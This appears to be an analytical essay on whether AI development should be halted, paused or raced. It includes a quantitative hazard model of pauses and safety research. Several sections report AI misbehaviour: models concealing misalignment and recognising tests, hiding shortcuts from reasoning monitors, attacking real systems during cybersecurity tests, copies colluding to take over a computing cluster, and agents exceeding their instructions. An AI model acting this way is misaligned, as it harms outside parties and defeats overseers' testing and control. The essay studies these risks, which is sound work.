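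The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better. It took effect in 1970, has 191 members and has no end date, but Scher and colleagues count four countries that got nuclear weapons without joining it or after leaving it: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Four failures in 56 years is about 7% a year, or 5% without Israel, which probably had its bomb before 1970. The world can live with a few extra nuclear powers, but a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once. The comparison may be too pessimistic about such a ban, because countries can build a bomb with 1940s technology, while only a handful of factories make advanced AI chips.

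*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023) argues for an indefinite limit on the computing that anyone may use to train a model, and cites human cloning as a technology that humanity has chosen not to pursue. Humanity has given up some technologies like this without much trouble, but cloning offers no great commercial or military advantage. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that most such comparisons share this weakness, since AI is likely to be extremely useful to companies and armies well before it becomes dangerous enough to stop.

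Governments might also abandon a stop that everyone was obeying. Friedman argues that inspectors can detect violations but can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or the balance of power change. Friedman is criticising Plan A, but the point may apply even more to a stop, because a freeze now would leave American companies ahead. Friedman expects China to regard any deal that preserves a decisive American lead as containment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) worries instead that China would happily sign and then cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. If so, the breakdown rate would be high from the first day.

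Better technology could defeat even a stop that remained politically popular. Suppose that the weakest dangerous model would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP with the methods of 2025, though nobody knows the real figure. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed to a third each year, someone could train that model within MIRI's upper limit after about six years. After ten and a half years it would need only $10^{22}$ FLOP, which 16 chips can do in a week without anybody's permission. Better chips would bring these dates closer. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

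This is why they want to ban the research as well. If the ban halved the pace of improvement, the times in the example would lengthen to about 13 and 21 years. But progress isn't always steady. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress in one step. Another discovery like that, or an approach to AI that needs few chips, could ruin the agreement with little warning.

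Progress might also slow on its own. Barnett and Scher note that good ideas may get harder to find, and that people breaking the ban would lack the chips to test them. One reader discussing *AI 2040* guessed that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, limits on chips would achieve much of what a research ban would.

The formula's constant $q$ is therefore a simplification. A stop that starts with a 1% annual breakdown rate has a 26% chance of failing within 30 years if the rate never changes, and a 70% chance if the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points each year as enforcement gets harder.

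### An indefinite halt or a pause near human level

Plan A is meant to finish the necessary work before its deal collapses. In the mid-2030s, companies pause when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and set vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. The pause can continue past 2040 if alignment is still unsolved. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the view behind the plan is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Plan S, the indefinite shutdown, is for those who think people can prevent superintelligence, or who want a much longer delay.

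Kokotajlo doubts that Plan S would last, and he also objects that it gives up most of what AI could offer. He thinks AIs near human level would be weak enough to control with fairly ordinary methods, yet strong enough to double the economy every year. He also thinks they would speed up alignment research. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking at 100 times human speed, might do it in a few years. Plan A thus accepts some extra danger now in return for a much larger $s$.

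Alexander argues for the same pace on the basis of deadlines. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a government secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. A deal that had achieved nothing by then would be at risk even if everybody still supported it. The deadline is less pressing for anyone who thinks governments frightened enough to sign wouldn't run a secret project.

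Scher and colleagues don't trust the AIs that Plan A relies on, because any AI able to solve alignment for superintelligence may already be dangerous. Plan A also requires regulators to judge correctly, year after year, how much more capability to allow. Kokotajlo concedes that anyone who is really afraid of regulators' mistakes should choose Plan S.

One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that governments are much better at controlling physical objects than ideas, and illustrated this with a hypothetical story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI smoother to use. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it gets an answer from India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. A month later, testers find signs that the method makes AIs more likely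 to scheme against people, but by then the president is dealing with other things.

The same reader proposed a tougher version of Plan S, in which governments destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. If the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10–20 years to rebuild and train advanced AI, and could use that time to revive the deal. Reviving it after half of all breakdowns would have the same effect as halving $q$, and would cut the eventual risk in the earlier example from 19% to about 12%. Scher and colleagues considered a similar idea but chose to keep the chips so people could keep using today's AI. An *AI 2040* author replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much bigger advantage if nobody else had any.

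Supporters of a long stop also need a reason to expect a later attempt to go better. The reader with the chip proposal hopes that the world will become more peaceful and democratic, as Europe has since 1926. Another reader wants to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations can decide what to do. An *AI 2040* author replied that raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would take at least 40 years and probably more than 60. They also doubted that smarter people would be more cautious, because many very smart people already work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

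Lifland's estimates of takeover risk, 28% under Plan A and 75% in a race, give a rough idea of how much a stop would have to achieve. If a stop has a 3% chance of breaking down each year, the formula gives it a lower eventual risk than Plan A only if the later risk falls by more than about 5% a year. At a 6.5% breakdown rate, the later risk would have to fall by about 11% a year, which would be hard for human researchers to achieve when they aren't allowed to build better AI. But someone who distrusts the AIs in Plan A and puts its risk at 60% would prefer a stop with a 3% breakdown rate even if the later risk fell by only 1% a year.

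## Why building as fast as possible carries substantial risk

At full speed, companies would hand AI research over to AIs as soon as the AIs could do it. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of this research by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. This is arguably dangerous because AIs that do research would shorten the time between generations of models, so each generation would get less testing. Some of the faults that testers missed would stay hidden until nobody could undo the damage, and any company that stopped to fix problems would fall behind its competitors.

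### Shorter gaps and less testing

Suppose a company takes six months to get from one generation to the next, and each generation is good enough at research to make the following gap 30% shorter. (These numbers are invented.) The gaps are then 6 months, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 and so on. However many generations follow, the total never exceeds

$$6\,(1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2 + \dots) = \frac{6}{1-0.7} = 20 \text{ months}.$$

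Ten generations take about 19 months instead of five years. If thorough testing takes two months, from the fifth gap onwards each new model arrives before testers have finished with the last one. By the tenth gap they have about a week. Real gaps would stop shrinking at some point, since training runs need time and chips, but in this example testers fall behind when the gap is still six weeks. The company could refuse to use any model until testers had finished with it, but then it would no longer be going at full speed.

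In the most worrying case that IFP describes, AI capabilities jump every week or every day by as much as they did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. A company's monitoring would then fall behind its models, people would oversee less of the work, and a model with a tendency to do harm might end up in charge of developing its successors. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, accepts at least part of this argument. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that uncertainty about alignment is a reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

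Testers need time to invent new tests as well as run old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. So a company may learn less from a month of testing than it used to.

### Faults that stay hidden

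Engineers make most technologies safe by trial and error, which works if they can see the failures and survive them. The AI Futures Project points out that when a single failure is irreversible, evaluating it afterwards is no use, so people have to estimate the risk in advance.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies might not be able to fix each problem as it came up, because a very capable AI might realise that it was misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needed to. A clean test result could then mean either that the AI was safe or that it knew about the test.

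How much this matters depends on how many misaligned models the test misses. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a test catches 90% of misaligned models and passes all the aligned ones. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. But if misaligned models often recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 30% of them, that chance rises to about 15%. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

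There is some evidence that models can do this. According to a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests. The models often notice that the setting looks fake. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it was, though the finding doesn't show that models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

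Developers can also hide a fault from themselves by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall didn't prove that the model was taking fewer. Google noticed, and gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A team short of time might have seen the 61% fall and continued without checking for hidden shortcuts.

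### The price of stopping to fix something

Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart a training run with a different design. Under Plan C, the leading company has a lead of perhaps two to nine months. Three restarts of four months each would take twelve months, longer than the whole lead.

Safer designs may also cost more to run. The AI Futures Project's examples include AIs that reason only in ways people can read, and extra AIs that watch for misbehaviour. It imagines regulation under which companies would agree to use methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that adopted the safer methods alone would fall about two years behind its competitors, while everyone shared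 the benefit of the lower risk.

Kokotajlo therefore thinks that a few months would not be enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AIs. Hidden faults, repeated training runs and more expensive designs would all add delays. He also argues from common sense that making a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values is a deep unsolved problem, and that most things take longer than three months.

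Kokotajlo's appeal to common sense is weaker than it sounds, because he himself imagines AIs that think at 100 times human speed, which could do 25 years of thinking in three months. His other points are stronger. Training runs and experiments wouldn't speed up a hundredfold, and the AIs' thinking is useful only if they are trustworthy, which is what the researchers would be trying to establish.

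### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but carried on in most reruns.

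Anthropic at first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After a longer investigation, it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning: the models had explained away evidence that gave them a reason to stop. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

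Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this serious. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Both findings support the claim that testers miss things. They don't show that haste was to blame, since a company working at half the speed could have misconfigured the same test. The incidents also seem to be rare, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

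In each of Anthropic's cases, a single copy of the model acted alone. IFP reports that in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July, several copies of unreleased models worked together and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters before attacking outside services.

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Outsiders can't examine the models, so the report is mainly evidence of what well-placed people believe, though it also suggests that commercial pressure hasn't stopped them from voicing doubts.

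### How fast takeoff could be

If AI speeds up research only slightly, the gaps between generations won't shrink much and the argument from speed is much weaker. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's team spent 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

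A doubling may not sound like much, but the effect on researchers would have to be far larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Let $c$ be the growth in ability that comes from using more computing power for training, and $a$ the growth that comes from better methods. To double the total while $c$ stays the same, methods must improve

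$$\frac{2(c+a)-c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

times as fast. If $c$ is between half of $a$ and all of it, that is 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, progress grows only with the square root of labour. The work done by researchers must then have risen by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas have already gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

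Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under the same square-root relationship, another tenfold increase in labour, with no more computing power for experiments, would speed up the search for methods only about threefold, and by less as ideas got harder to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. The doubling counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster, but a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some methods also work well only in very large training runs, which might slow AIs that can't get more chips, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small. Davidson is unsure whether progress would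 keep accelerating, but thinks it would become much faster than today's if AIs did all the research.

The doubling is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that estimates from different analyses of the benchmarks range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

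*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's page of running comments, argues instead that Anthropic's speed-up looks like one OpenAI had in 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. On an index of AI ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without this training. Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit a year later. METR's redacted evidence might show which explanation is right, but outsiders can't check it.

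OpenAI's own figures raise a similar problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

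That is a startling change, but AI may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a lot of spare computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the loss leaves out the later stages of training, that OpenAI used only a small sample of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. General indexes of ability show no matching jump. METR's hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

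By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. He may have been speaking loosely, or the situation may have changed quickly.

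IFP found evidence on both sides and concluded that the size of any acceleration is uncertain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is much less clear that each speed-up will lead to another. If it doesn't, racing is less dangerous than the argument above suggests, and a deliberate slowdown also achieves less.

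### Could companies fix alignment as they go?

The same incidents can support a more hopeful view. Anthropic found the faults and published them, and its newer models have fewer of them. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. Earlier models had shown milder forms of it, so there was some warning.

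AIs can also help fix faults. IFP describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. If serious faults always show up first as small ones, and AIs help to fix them, a company might get through a fast takeoff without a catastrophe. Greenblatt's estimate of 45% for the race allows a greater chance of this than Kokotajlo's 90%.

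But Anthropic's progress is on faults it has already seen, and it could not identify a single root cause. The newer models did harm in the reconstruction only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so Anthropic is wary of assuming that they would behave equally well in the real world. It has also added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks. That is sensible, but companies tend to get better at whatever they test, so good scores on these tests will be weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought of.

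Fixing problems along the way also depends on finding them in time. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't discover it until August. Nothing terrible followed, because the model was not very dangerous. In a fast takeoff, seven months could cover several generations of models, and a faulty model might help build its successors before anyone found the fault.

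### From misbehaviour to extinction

The models in Anthropic's incidents were trying to complete their assigned exercises. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to hide their actions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, although METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

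Faults like these would lead to extinction only if AIs became far more capable, remained misaligned, defeated people's attempts to stop them, and then killed everyone. The 2026 evidence is mostly about whether AIs might remain misaligned without anyone noticing. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and Lifland's 75% for a takeover in a race are judgments about much more of this sequence.

The incidents are only weak evidence that alignment is hard, because present methods are imperfect even if good ones are within reach. In the earlier invented example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the risk without a pause is 80% if it is hard and 20% if it is easy. If incidents like these had a 95% chance of happening when alignment is hard and a 70% chance when it is easy, seeing them would raise the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 58%, and the risk without a pause from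 50% to about 55%.

Proof that a model had concealed a long-term goal from its testers would be much stronger evidence that alignment is hard. If testers had a 20% chance of finding such a model when alignment is hard and a 4% chance when it is easy, finding one would raise the risk from 50% to 70%.

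## How extra time is converted into lower risk

A slower pace gives testers more time to find faults in AI models, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it. Waiting also carries risk, because existing models could do harm in the meantime. Whether a delay lowers the total risk depends on how much people learn during it and how dangerous the wait is.

### State risk and step risk

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% per company per month is a hazard rate. To turn hazard rates into a probability, add them up over the whole period to get a total, $H$. The probability of catastrophe is then

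$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the later months matter only if nothing went wrong in the earlier ones. The gap is wider for larger risks. For example, a total hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75%.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk builds up with the time spent in a given condition. If a company is running an AI that might escape its control, for example, each extra month adds to the chance that it will. Step risk comes from moving to a new level of capability, however long the move takes, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain. Each day spent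 high up is dangerous, and so is each stretch of the climb, so a slower climber faces more dangerous days and still has to climb every stretch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must take five steps to reach its goal. Each step adds 0.1 to the total hazard, and running the current model adds 0.01 a month. With three months per step, the steps contribute 0.5 and the time contributes 0.15, so the chance of catastrophe is 48%. With six months per step, the time contributes 0.3 instead, and the chance rises to 55%. If researchers use the slower schedule to halve every hazard, the chance falls to 33%. They must cut the hazards by about 19% for the slower schedule to be no riskier than the faster one.

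For the general case, let $F$ be the level of capability, running from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Let $h(F)$ be the state hazard per month at each level, $k(F)$ the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and $F'$ the speed at which capability is rising. If nobody does any useful safety research, the total is

$$H = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{h(F)}{F'} + k(F)\right] dF.$$

Only the first term depends on speed, and a slower pace raises it. In Gan's example, limits on research computing lengthen takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

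Testing is a form of learning, so this is consistent with the argument that racing is dangerous because each generation of models gets less testing. Two months of tests make a step in development safer because the testers find something out about the model and act on it. If they did no work in those two months, the model would be just as dangerous afterwards.

A pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing, so a company can afterwards move faster through the later, more dangerous levels and spend less time at each. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by almost five points in this way. This result depends on the assumption that hurrying doesn't make a step riskier. If it does, the faster catch-up could add risk.

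### Adding safety knowledge

Gan's model covers the takeoff from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. The hazard rate at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,F'\right]e^{-S},$$

where $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is the state hazard and the second is the step hazard. Knowledge scales both down in the same proportion: adding 0.69 to $S$ halves them. It also keeps its value, so something learned from a weak model goes on protecting people from every stronger one.

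Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's hypothetical example, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of irreversible takeover, and regulation lowers that risk to 40%. He assumes that the regulation is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual rate, and that the race then runs as it would have without the pause.

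At full speed the total hazard is 1.386. A 40% risk corresponds to a total of 0.511. To get from one to the other in 12 months, research must remove about 8.3% of all later hazard each month. After a year, the later hazard is 0.356 times what it was, or 0.493. The models that exist during the pause add 0.018. So

$$1.386 \times 0.356 + 0.018 \approx 0.511, \qquad 1 - e^{-0.511} \approx 40\%.$$

The calculation's result of 40% is also one of its inputs, as is the 75%. It shows what the AI Futures Project's two judgments imply about safety research, but is not evidence that either judgment is right. If regulation worth a year's pause lowered the risk only to 65%, the same method would give a rate of about 2.5% a month, less than a third of the fitted rate. Since the catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control, the risk of extinction would be lower than these figures.

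Waiting adds so little because the danger comes late. At full speed, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, and a hazard that stayed at 1.20 would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. This is partly because AI speeds up AI research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then covers the upper half of its range in those three months, and partly because Gan assumed that three quarters of the danger lies in that upper half. The model also includes no danger after takeoff ends, on the hopeful view that expert-level AIs still under control could help to align their successors.

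### What actual delays might achieve

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

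The speed limit would work through a waiting period. Amodei suggests that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could make the wait longer.

The table below applies the fitted rate to several delays, as an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that each delay is a complete pause at the start of takeoff and that safety research continues as usual.

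| Length of pause | Later hazard removed | Risk, if it was 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days, as in OpenAI's September pause | 3% | 74% |
| 90 days, the longer of Amodei's initial waits | 22% | 66% |
| 1 year | 64% | 40% |
| 2 years | 87% | 18% |
| 4 years | 98% | 5% |

The results depend on the reader's starting judgments. For someone who estimates a 10% risk at full speed, a 90-day pause would lower it to about 8%. At the slower learning rate of 2.5% a month, the same pause would lower a 75% risk only to about 73%.

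Treating Amodei's waiting period as a pause is a simplification, because human researchers and older models would continue development during the wait. One wait would therefore delay progress by less than 90 days, but each much stronger model would require a new wait, and the delays would add up. Lifland models a generous version that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If each of those months reduced risk as much as a month at the start of takeoff, the fitted rate would bring the 75% down to 60–64%.

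The official length of a delay can be a poor guide to its effect. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will itself adopt a 14-day wait, which may grow. Lifland calculates that keeping to this throughout takeoff would delay the later milestone by about four weeks. But he estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

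OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says staff used the time to harden the company's research systems, attack those systems to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring of models. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while OpenAI studied smaller runs.

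OpenAI's second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*) lasted from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It followed incidents in which the company's agents exceeded their instructions. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

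The 11-day pause removes about 3% of later hazard at the fitted rate. That is probably an overestimate, because other companies kept training and the pause probably came before the start of the modelled takeoff. Some of the work done during the pause may also lose its value, since a monitor that catches one model's misbehaviour might miss a stronger model's. But the staff had just seen their models misbehave and knew what to look for, so they may have learned more than usual in those 11 days.

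Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would require many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. The fitted rate seems to support Lifland, since a two-year pause still leaves an 18% risk. The risk in this calculation never falls below about 2.7%, however long the pause, because existing models contribute that much during it. But the fitted rate comes from an example published by Lifland's own organisation, so it isn't an independent check on his view. Someone as hopeful as Amodei presumably thinks that research removes more than 8.3% a month, or that the risk at full speed is lower than 75%.

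### How productive safety research must be

A government might want to promise that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling, and that safety work will never delay development enough for a rival to catch up. Gan asks when it can keep both promises. He sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. He also requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

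At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling after about 13 months. If nobody did any safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling. Even with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted rate, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Researchers have 30 months, 18 from the full-speed takeoff and 12 from the permitted delay.

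The promises are therefore incompatible if the productivity of safety research is less than $17.2/30 \approx 0.57$ times the fitted rate. To reach this minimum, ordinary research must remove about 4.8% of later hazard each month. Below that level, no schedule of pauses and slowdowns will work, and the government would have to accept more risk or more delay. Even meeting the minimum does not guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI.

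Gan then proposes a policy meant to work in practice, which he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance capability. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so a year later the company can match its original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety.

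This policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted rate, which means ordinary research removes about 5.8% of later hazard a month. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. At the fitted rate it is 2%. Both are much lower than the 40% that follows an ordinary 12-month pause, because the company learns 2.74 times as fast when all of its computing power goes to safety, and nearly as fast during the 18 months of the replay. (It doesn't learn 20 times as fast, although it is using 20 times the usual share of its computing power, because Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns and that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing.)

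Customers get no service for 30 months, and it is hard to see how a company without customers could pay for its computing power to double five times. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the policy, and lists this among the model's limitations. A milder version spends seven and a half months learning and then gives customers about 39% of the computing power. They lose only 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years, and the remaining risk is 8%, but the policy achieves both results only if safety research is at least as productive as the fitted rate.

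If productivity turns out lower than a government expected, either the delay must be longer or the hazard will exceed the ceiling. In Gan's simulations, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling uses 12 months of delay at the fitted rate, 25 months at half that rate and 52 months at a quarter. Staying under the ceiling is also not enough by itself, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay avoids this because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period, and the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

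The minimum productivity stayed the same when Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, lowering the ceiling in proportion. It does depend on the rate he fitted to the 40%. Better evidence on how much research reduces the hazard would therefore be very useful, but is hard to get. Nobody knows, for example, how much the gains in safety research that IFP described would reduce the chance of a takeover.

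### Early pauses and late ones

In Gan's basic scenario, pausing at the start is better than waiting until the last three months of takeoff, even if most of the danger comes in those months. A month's research lowers all the hazard still to come, so it helps most at the start, when nearly all of the hazard lies ahead. Pausing is also safest at the start, because the models are weakest then.

Let $m$ be the rate at which knowledge grows during a pause, $A$ the total hazard still ahead and $w$ the state hazard of the model that exists at the time. A short pause then lowers the total hazard by about

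$$mA - w$$

for each month it lasts. The next table applies this to four starting dates, with safety research at its usual rate.

| Pause begins | Hazard already run | Removed by a month's research | Added by a month's wait | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 11% | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 24% | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 52% | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

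By month 17, pausing increases the risk, because the company would spend the pause with a very dangerous model and too little capability growth remains for new knowledge to make up for that. Pausing starts to increase the risk just before month 16, or somewhat later if the company moves its idle research computing to safety work.

Many researchers would object that early safety research isn't worth as much as this. Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 debate about pausing AI that alignment research needs strong models to study, so a pause before they exist may achieve little. Bostrom (2026) similarly argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that until AGI is available, researchers have to guess which methods will carry over from weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study it directly in controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work.

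Bostrom therefore expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, then several years at roughly the old rate, and very little after that. He weighs the benefits of a pause against the deaths from ordinary causes that would occur during it. Under many sets of assumptions, he finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, speeding up development before the pause is also worthwhile, because the productive period then starts sooner.

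The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governing. It objects to limiting research to a fixed share of computing power partly because most of the time gained would come while AIs were still relatively weak.

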